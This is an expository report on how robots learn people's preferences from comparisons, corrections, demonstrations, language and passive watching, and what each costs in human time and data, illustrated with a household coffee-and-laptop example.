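A choice between two options gives a robot at most 1 bit of information. If the robot has to learn four weights in a reward function, and each could take any of ten values, there are 10,000 combinations, so it needs at least 14 comparisons to guarantee finding the right one. Noisy answers, badly chosen pairs and additional weights all increase that number.

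In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of simulated robots, each a second or two long. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted their choices, while the robot practised to earn that reward. Teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips, a movement nobody could have demonstrated with their own body, took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

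More open-ended tasks can take much more feedback. On the podcast TalkRL, the researcher Rohin Shah discusses a competition to train agents in Minecraft for tasks such as building a waterfall and photographing it. Entrants could use demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or anything else they liked. According to the podcast's host, the winning team used more than 80,000 labelled images and a lot of hand engineering. The runner-up used a more general learning method and finished close behind.

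### Speaking up only when the robot is wrong

A person could also say nothing until the robot makes a mistake. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a robot that does one task after another for the same person. Each task has its own reward, which the robot knows, such as points for parking a car. The robot has to learn the person's other preferences, which apply to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours. For each task, the robot proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person is "surprised" and demonstrates what they would have done. Otherwise they do nothing.

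The robot keeps track of an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every set of weights not yet ruled out, and acts as if the weights at the centre were the true ones. When the person corrects it with a demonstration, that demonstration must score higher than the robot's policy under the true weights, which rules out every set of weights on one side of a flat cut through the centre. The robot then computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains the rest.

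With d weights, each correction multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))), so with four weights it removes at least 9.5%. The cuts never remove a small region around the true weights, because a policy based on weights that close would not have surprised the person. The volume therefore can't shrink forever, and the total number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε).

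If each weight lies between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, this gives about 175 corrections for four weights and 1,065 for ten. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 raises the figure for four weights only to 267.

These numbers are large because they hold even if an adversary picks the tasks to make the robot fail. In a kitchen where every morning is much the same, the robot might need one correction and then copy it. It would learn little about the person's preferences, but it would also make few mistakes until something unusual happened and the person had to correct it again. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm will make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d ln(1/ε), so a better method might remove one factor of d but not both.

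If the robot can design the tasks itself, the number of demonstrations no longer depends on d. Amin and colleagues give it a world in which the person can either stay in a state or leave for one with zero reward. The robot adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and learns from the person's choice whether their own reward for that state is above or below a certain level. Each task halves the remaining range, so seven are enough to find every state's reward to within 0.01.

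"Seven demonstrations" is misleading, though, because each one shows what the person would do in every state, while a real person shows one trip at a time. In a world of 1,000 states, seven such demonstrations contain about 7,000 yes-or-no answers.

Amin and colleagues therefore consider a version with single trips, in which the person starts from the state where the robot went wrong. If they started from the beginning, they might never reach that state, just as someone who makes good coffee rarely lets the pot sit too long. A single trip can be unrepresentative when chance affects the results, so the robot waits for a batch of corrections before it updates its beliefs. The guaranteed limit then grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance about quadruples the limit.

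All of this is theory, without experiments. It also counts only the demonstrations, even though the person has to check the robot's work on every task to notice a mistake.

A teacher who knows how the robot learns can do better by choosing demonstrations than by waiting for surprises. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that a fully informed teacher needs a number of demonstrations that grows only with ln(1/ε), where ε here is the remaining error in the robot's weights. They assume that the teacher can always find a demonstration that pushes the weights in nearly the right direction.

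### A push on the arm

Someone who sees a robot arm heading over their laptop will probably just push it away. To learn from this, the robot can compare the route it had planned with the route the person pushed it towards:

new weights = old weights + η × (feature totals of the corrected route − feature totals of the planned route).

The learner in Kamalaruban and colleagues' driving simulator used the same rule, with a demonstration in place of the corrected route. The step size η sets how far the weights move with each update.

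Suppose the robot initially estimates a weight of −1 for each step and an extra −0.5 for each step beside the laptop, so it plans the straight route. The person pushes it onto the way round, which has two more steps in total but two fewer beside the laptop. With η = 0.25, the weight for a step goes from −1 to −0.5 and the extra weight beside the laptop goes from −0.5 to −1. After this one push, the straight route is worth −4 and the way round −3, so the robot now plans the way round.

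But the push also halved the penalty the robot gives to extra steps. The person probably didn't intend this, and the robot may now take needless detours elsewhere. A person can't easily push a robot arm in a way that changes only one feature.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) tested learning from people's pushes on a real robot arm. In the practice task, for example, the arm's original path came too close to the person. One version of the robot learned from each push during the movement. The other, an impedance controller, gave way when pushed but didn't change its objective. With the learning version, people used less force and spent less of the 15-second movement pushing, and the robot did the task better by the measure the researchers had set. All three differences were statistically significant (F of 86 for force, 76 for time and 22 for the task, all p below 0.0001), but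 these statistics don't show how large the differences were.

So a robot can learn something useful within a single movement, without a separate lesson. But the comparison was with a robot that learned nothing, so it doesn't show whether a robot learns more from a few pushes than from a full demonstration.

Treating each push separately can also mislead the robot. Someone might lift the arm over a laptop and then press it back down towards the table. The first push alone suggests that they want the cup carried high, and the second that they want it low. Together, the pushes show that the height matters only near the laptop. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) proposes that robots interpret such pushes jointly. Some earlier methods also considered corrections together, but only after the movement had ended, too late to improve it.

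### When telling beats showing

Most people would tell the robot about the laptop. The best comparisons of telling and showing come from experiments in which people taught other people.

In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had 164 teacher-learner pairs play a game in which the learner had eight seconds to steer a character around and collect coloured shapes. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its colour and form. The learner saw the colours and shapes but not the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or played the round again while the learner watched. Some teachers saw what the learner saw as well as the values, while others saw only the values. The table gives the learners' average final scores.

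| | Teacher also sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

Learners without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes were practically useless. These teachers couldn't write "pink is good", so they wrote remarks like "top left corner is the best", which no longer applied in the next round. Demonstrations worked just as well when the teacher couldn't see these features, because the learner could see the colours of the valuable objects the teacher walked to.

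In this game, telling did no better than showing, even when both players saw the same things. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, found that the result depends on how complicated the lesson is. In the 2023 game, every object was worth 1 or −1, and 208 pairs completed it, each with one of three kinds of rule for which objects were good. The simplest kind depended on one feature, such as colour. A harder kind combined two features (for example, filled pink shapes and hollow blue ones were good). The hardest involved colour, shape and filling. At the end, learners said which of the eight possible kinds of object were good.

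In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with telling as with showing for the simplest rule, 2.3 times as high for the middle one and 3.6 times as high for the hardest. People who learned from demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For example, if most of the objects a teacher collects are triangles, a learner may conclude that triangles are good.

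A second experiment, with 284 pairs, again hid the objects' features from some of the teachers. This made telling, but not showing, much less effective. Even for the simplest rule, pairs who had to rely on messages about locations scored lower over the game than pairs who used demonstrations. The teachers sending messages could have listed every object's value, and one did so in every round, but most found this too laborious.

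Learners might have learned more from demonstrations if teachers had chosen them more carefully. In the 2020 game, the teachers' own scores didn't count, so they could have picked up a bad object just to teach the learner something, but most played as well as they could. In the second experiment of the 2023 study, 75% of demonstrations earned the highest possible score. By this report's definitions, most of these demonstrations were expert rather than instructive. The experiments therefore compare telling with ordinary showing, not with carefully chosen examples. Teachers may not have seen a need to choose more carefully, since with the two-feature rule they rated demonstrating as easy, while their learners found the demonstrations hard to learn from.

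Computer simulations have produced similar results. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) trained neural networks to teach each other without any human language to build on. Demonstrations worked better for easy tasks and language for hard ones. Language also held up better when the teacher knew the task poorly.

For a robot, the lesson about shared features is probably the most important. If the robot has no feature for fragility, someone who tells it to "be careful with anything fragile" is like the teacher who can't see the learner's screen. Language models help because they connect ordinary words to many features that no designer listed. But a robot that understands "keep away from the laptop" knows only that the penalty is above zero, not whether it is 0.5, for which the straight route would be right, or 4. A demonstration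 at a table with a well-chosen detour shows the robot how large the penalty is.

Robots can also ask questions in words, as the arm built by Merker and colleagues and the household assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do. Sumers and colleagues allowed only one-way messages, so their learners couldn't ask "what do you mean by the top one?" A robot that can ask should have less trouble when it and the person see different things.

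### Learning while helping

Many of these methods collect the person's answers before the robot starts work. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that a robot should learn while it works. Suppose someone wants either tea or coffee and will be in the kitchen in four minutes. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts must wait until they arrive to ask which they want. A robot that learns while helping can boil the water now, since both drinks need it, and ask when the person comes in. If boiling takes four minutes, they get their drink four minutes sooner.

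The second robot also needs fewer answers. If the laptop is in its bag today, the robot has no reason to ask about it, but a robot that must learn the complete reward function before starting would still have to ask. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites Shah and colleagues on this advantage, which is that an assistant can focus on reducing the uncertainty that affects its own decisions. The assistant in that paper advises people and learns about their biases as well as their rewards.

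*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, by Mark Woodward and colleagues, points out that people usually have to provide rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what the robot will find difficult. A full demonstration may also contain far more information than the robot needs. The researchers instead trained two artificial agents together. In one task, only the first agent knew which fruit to collect, and the second had to work this out by watching. During the experiments, the agents learned to share information, seek it out and answer questions, although nobody had programmed a way for them to communicate. The second agent could then infer the right fruit from a human partner's movements, and Woodward and colleagues report that the pair did better than the person alone.

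Laidlaw and colleagues' building assistant, which learned from people's corrections while it placed blocks, is a larger example of the same approach.

A robot that starts helping before it has finished learning can also do harm, especially if it is wrong about what the person might want. *AvE* (2020) compared assistants that infer a person's goal with assistants that aim for *empowerment*, keeping as many outcomes as possible within the person's reach. Inferring the goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, the empowering assistant could help people succeed significantly more often, although those who succeeded took longer.

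The robot can also be wrong about how well people know their own preferences. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a robot with the right model of how a person was learning their preferences helped all four kinds of imperfect learner tested. A robot that assumed the person already knew what they liked, apart from occasional mistakes, could leave them worse off than having no robot.

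## What each way costs in human time and data

Sixteen ordinary trips with a coffee cup can take up less of a person's time than one lesson, because the person would have made those trips anyway. Suppose a robot can learn the same thing from n taught examples, which take t seconds of the person's time each, or from k times as many watched ones, which each add w seconds to the person's day. Watching saves human time when

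k · n · w < n · t, which means w/t < 1/k.

One taught example was worth about 16 watched examples on one of Cakmak and Lopes's maps (k = 16) and about 8 on the other (k = 8). Watching therefore takes less human time only if a watched example takes less than about 6% as long as a taught one on the first map, or about 12% on the second. If a lesson takes a minute, including clearing the table and putting the cup back, the limits are 3.75 and 7.5 seconds.

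This comparison counts only the time people spend beyond their normal routine. Someone whose kitchen already has a camera spends almost no extra time by making coffee in front of it. If they have to spend a minute each morning putting on a head-mounted camera, the result depends on how many useful examples the morning provides. With 20 examples, each takes 3 extra seconds, and watching takes less time than teaching even at k = 16. With five, each takes 12 extra seconds, and teaching takes less time even at k = 8.

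The value of k also rises with the precision the robot needs, so watching is better suited to learning roughly what someone wants than to learning it precisely. To find someone's longest acceptable detour to within 10 centimetres, a robot that watches random choices needs about 5 times as many as a robot that picks the choices itself. For 1 centimetre it needs about 28 times as many, and for 1 millimetre about 200 times. For watching to take no more human time than teaching, a watched choice can therefore take at most 21% as long as a taught one at 10 centimetres, 3.5% at 1 centimetre and 0.5% at 1 millimetre.

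### The price of a deliberate demonstration

Robotics labs often collect deliberate demonstrations by *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work this takes for robots with human-like hands. Each session needed two people and produced 38 demonstrations per person-hour. Someone filming their own hands produced 214 in an hour. A filmed demonstration therefore took 18% as much human time as a teleoperated one, so filming saves time if the robot needs fewer than 5.6 times as many filmed demonstrations as teleoperated ones.

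Other measurements of this ratio vary widely. *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40 seconds for a filmed demonstration and 60 for a teleoperated one, a ratio of only 1.5. In *RoboPaint* (2026), teleoperation took 2.6 times as long as a human demonstration for picking up and putting down an object, and about five times as long for clearing a table or folding clothes. In *HuMI* (2026), experienced users recorded 60 usable demonstrations of drawing a sword in 15 minutes without a robot, but only 18 by teleoperation. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) cites the highest ratio, about 10, from an earlier system, with 1,400 human demonstrations an hour against 135 teleoperated ones. At that ratio, filming would save time at k = 8 but not at k = 16.

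These ratios all compare ways of teaching, not watching with teaching, because people performed the task for the robot's benefit in every case. Filming a demonstration makes teaching quicker, which makes watching harder to justify. At Lee and colleagues' rates, a teleoperated lesson takes 95 seconds of work and a filmed one takes 17. If 16 ordinary examples are worth one lesson, watching saves time only if each example takes less than about 6 seconds of work, or about 1 second when the lesson is filmed.

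A bad interface can waste more of a teacher's time than a poor choice of examples. In *DexDirect*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten beginners try three ways of operating the same robot arm and hand. With the researchers' own system, people pulled the arm around by a handle while a webcam tracked the fingers of their other hand for the robot to copy. They removed a wooden block from a Jenga tower in 94% of attempts, taking about 10 seconds each time. With a phone-based controller, they succeeded 69% of the time and took 50 seconds. With cameras alone, they succeeded 44% of the time and took 36 seconds, and nobody managed to wipe a whiteboard clean or type a three-letter word. Across five tasks, the handle produced 3.2 times as many successful demonstrations as the phone and 17.2 times as many as the cameras.

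Equipment adds to the cost. *AoE* (2026), a paper on collecting first-person video, puts the equipment for one person at over $50,000 for teleoperation and over $2,000 for headsets or motion-capture gloves, and treats passive video as free. But someone still has to film it, and Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reports on people across India who earn money by recording their housework. More elaborate recordings can also cost a lot in wages. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla was offering up to $48 an hour to people who would wear motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets to train its humanoid robots.

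### Thousands of hours of other people's work

Large-scale robot training comes closest to plain watching when it uses footage of people doing their usual jobs. The *HubEgo-100K* dataset (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 people who filmed their own unscripted work with a phone on their head. For DROID, a well-known robot dataset, 50 people spent 12 months collecting 350 hours of robot demonstrations. Commercial collections of footage may be far larger. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the startup Memories.ai says its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing its platform.

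Researchers usually train a model on human video first and then fine-tune it on robot demonstrations. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used up to 20,854 hours of human video, with software estimates of wrist and finger movements. It then used 100 teleoperated robot demonstrations of each task, or 20 for rolling up a shirt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the robot's average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, or a little under 0.1 per doubling.

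The gains were slower in *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), where simulated robots succeeded 69.5% of the time without human video, 71.2% with 100 hours of it and 80.0% with 10,000. Beyond 100 hours, each tenfold increase in video added an average of about 4.4 percentage points. The movement estimates may not be essential, since *Ego Guidance* (2026) found that video without action labels still improved performance on unfamiliar robot tasks.

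In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then fine-tuned both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks missing from those demonstrations, the model trained on human video had 20% lower error in predicting robot actions. On familiar tasks, their errors were close. But they matched the data by hours, and people work faster than teleoperated robots. In their 100-hour sets, the human video contained about 45,000 demonstrations and the robot recordings about 8,000. Human video was therefore better per hour, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was better per demonstration.

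On a real robot, the model trained on human video succeeded 90% of the time with unfamiliar objects, while a model without this training never succeeded, so the video was useful. However, the test didn't include the model trained on robot recordings.

The same 20,854 hours can serve every robot that uses the model, which would come to 75 seconds per robot if there were a million of them. For the person at home, the time that matters is the teaching their own robot still needs.

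### Knowing how and knowing what someone wants

Most of these studies measured whether a robot could do a task, not whether it had learned how a particular person wants the task done. Lee and colleagues counted a pouring attempt as successful if the robot tilted the bottle over the cup, even if it had carried the bottle over someone's laptop on the way. Zheng and colleagues took off 0.1 for a messily folded shirt, but they set that standard themselves and applied it to every fold. Han and colleagues' robot did infer a reward, but they still judged the robot by whether it moved the block.

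The scale of the data doesn't solve this problem, because the median contributor to *HubEgo-100K* recorded about 21 minutes. The collection covers thousands of people but contains very little about any one of them. A robot could learn from it that people usually hold cups upright and keep drinks away from electronics. That would be a useful starting belief, like the knowledge GRACE takes from a language model, but the robot still wouldn't know how far this particular person will walk to avoid their laptop.

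Editing may also remove some of the evidence of people's preferences. Amirian and colleagues kept only the parts of each recording in which the person's hands were doing the named task. This makes sense for teaching a skill, but it could well cut the moment when someone stops making coffee to move a laptop out of the way, which might be the most informative part of the recording.

We therefore can't draw conclusions about preferences by putting a skill-learning result into the break-even rule. Lee and colleagues' robot needed only about twice as many filmed demonstrations as teleoperated ones, but k could still be 2, 8 or 16 when a robot is trying to learn what someone wants.

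### What watching misses

Watching can be a very inefficient way to learn about rare situations. If someone forgets the coffee pot one morning in 100, a single lesson can replace about 300 mornings of watching. If the lesson takes a minute, watching saves the person time only if it takes less than 0.2 seconds of their time each morning.

A person may also have preferences that they never act on. If someone always puts the laptop away before making coffee, the robot never sees how they would carry a cup past it. Watching for more mornings wouldn't change this, so teaching is better even if watching takes none of the person's time. Similarly, people can't always do what they would like. If the kitchen has only one table, the robot can't tell whether they like it from the fact that they use it.

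The robot also sees habits and mistakes. Osa and colleagues warn that recordings of experts include unnecessary motions, which the robot shouldn't copy. Even pace can carry over. The people Lee and colleagues filmed moved about 25% faster than the teleoperated robot, and a robot trained on their videos became faster too. When the researchers slowed the movements to the teleoperated speed, success on the four main tasks rose from 76% to 86%. At twice the teleoperated speed, it fell to 57%. Those robots learned a skill, but inferring a reward from watching people poses the same problem. If a person rushes every morning to catch a train, the robot may conclude that they care more about speed than about a dry table.

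### What teaching distorts

Teaching a robot changes where people act. According to *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026), hardware and safety limits confine the teleoperation of humanoid robots to the laboratory. A person who shows a robot how to carry a cup across an empty lab bench never has to take into account the mess on a real kitchen table.

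Operating a robot can also change how people move. Ma and colleagues compared about two hours of recordings from each of their datasets and found that the robot recordings were jerkier, contained much more idle time and covered a smaller part of the space around the body. Some of this comes from the controls and the slow robot arm, but a robot inferring preferences might not account for that. If the operator pauses beside the laptop to find the right button, the robot could mistake the pause for caution.

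Teachers sometimes distort their actions deliberately. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, teachers stepped back and forth, and a robot that took these steps literally could conclude that they like pacing.

Fatigue is another likely problem. In Kim and colleagues' *DexDirect* study, people found the handle less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the other controls, but more physically demanding. They worked on each task for only two or three minutes at a time, so the results don't show how their demonstrations would change over an afternoon. Paid demonstrators can work much longer; Tesla's advertisement asked for people who could walk for more than seven hours a day.

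Teachers can also leave out what seems obvious. Someone might show a robot where the spare coffee is without thinking to say that the cup must stay upright. Watching has an advantage here, because the person holds the cup upright on every ordinary trip, whether or not they think about it. Lessons can easily be incomplete even when there is little to teach, as happened when some volunteers in Cakmak and Lopes's study stopped too soon.

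### Watching first, then teaching a little

Watching and teaching each supply some of what the other leaves out, so a robot can watch first and save the person's lessons for whatever is still unclear. Lee and colleagues measured how much such combinations reduce the work of teaching skills by training robots on four pick-and-place tasks with different mixtures of filmed and teleoperated demonstrations.

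| Demonstrations of each task | Person-hours for all four tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 filmed and 15 teleoperated | 1.86 | 36% |
| 100 filmed | 1.87 | 52% |
| 25 filmed and 25 teleoperated | 3.10 | 50% |
| 50 teleoperated | 5.26 | 47% |
| 50 filmed and 50 teleoperated | 6.20 | 71% |

The 100 filmed demonstrations did about as well as 50 teleoperated ones and took roughly a third of the work. Adding 50 filmed demonstrations to the 50 teleoperated ones took less than an extra hour and raised success from 47% to 71%. But a mixture wasn't always the better use of time, since for the same 1.9 hours of work, filming alone gave 52% success and an even split gave only 36%.

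How much time filming saves depends heavily on k, the number of recordings needed to replace one remote-controlled run. In Chen and colleagues' curtain-pulling task, a recording also took about 18% as much time as a remote-controlled run, but the robot needed four times as many recordings as runs instead of twice as many, so filming saved 27% of the time instead of 64%.

The table doesn't include the work of building the system that turns videos of people into videos of robots. Lee and colleagues trained this system on the teleoperated demonstrations of the same four tasks, along with other robot videos. Those demonstrations alone took 5.26 person-hours, so anyone who had to build the system for just these four tasks would save no time. The system becomes worthwhile with new tasks. On seven tasks that nobody had teleoperated, two robots succeeded an average of 60% of the time with the converted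 videos and 2% without them.

Zheng and colleagues needed very little teleoperation for each new task. After training on the large collection of human video, their model trained on 344 tabletop tasks, using about 50 hours of closely matched human demonstrations and 4 hours of robot ones. It then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. With the same number of demonstrations for each of three water bottles, it succeeded at unscrewing them 55% of the time. Without either of the earlier stages, the robot failed at both tasks, so the single robot demonstration covers only the last stage of training, which needed the least data.

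Choosing relevant video can also reduce the need for robot data. With about 6 hours of robot data, *SiMDex* (2026) achieved about 58% success by adding human videos similar to the robot's tasks, compared with 41% without them. Four times as much robot data hardly improved on this. However, the researchers picked the videos using about 12 hours of robot demonstrations, so a lab with only 6 hours might do worse.

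### A week with a household robot

The same approach could work for preferences. Suppose a robot already knows how to carry a cup and wants to find out, to within a centimetre, how long a detour someone will accept to avoid their laptop. It knows only that the limit is between 0 and 1 metre. Watching an ordinary trip costs the person 3 seconds, because they have to charge the camera and delete private footage. In a lesson, the robot rearranges the table to create a detour of its choice and the person carries a cup across, which takes a minute. If the detours on ordinary trips vary at random and the person makes no mistakes, the costs look like this:

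| Ordinary trips watched | Average gap left | Lessons still needed | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 centimetres | 7 | 7 minutes |
| 12 | 15 centimetres | 4 | 4.6 minutes |
| 24 | 8 centimetres | 3 | 4.2 minutes |
| 49 | 4 centimetres | 2 | 4.5 minutes |
| 99 | 2 centimetres | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 199 | 1 centimetre | 0 | 10 minutes |

In the best plan in the table, the robot watches 24 trips and then the person gives it three lessons. This takes 40% less of the person's time than lessons alone and 58% less than watching alone. At four trips a day, the robot would finish watching in six days instead of the 50 it would need without lessons.

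The robot should switch from watching to lessons when the next lesson would take less of the person's time than the watching it replaces. A lesson takes one minute and halves the gap. After 12 trips, the robot could also halve the gap by watching 13 more, which would take 39 seconds of the person's time, so it should keep watching. After 24 trips, it would need to watch another 25, which would take 75 seconds, so it should switch to a lesson.

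Different assumptions would change the plan. If each watched trip took half a second of the person's time, all 199 would take less than two minutes and the robot wouldn't need lessons, provided that the person didn't mind waiting 50 days. If the table looked the same every morning, the robot would learn nothing more from watching after the first trip and should start the lessons the next day. The robot would need only two lessons from someone who already knew their exact limit, but probably a few more than the table lists from someone who made mistakes near it.

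During those six days, the robot would also see the person hold the cup upright on every trip, which they might never have thought to teach. It probably wouldn't see them deal with a forgotten coffee pot. Continuing to watch until that happened could take 15 minutes of the person's time in all, so it would be better for them to spend one more minute showing the robot what to do. The whole process would then take just over five minutes of their time over about a week.
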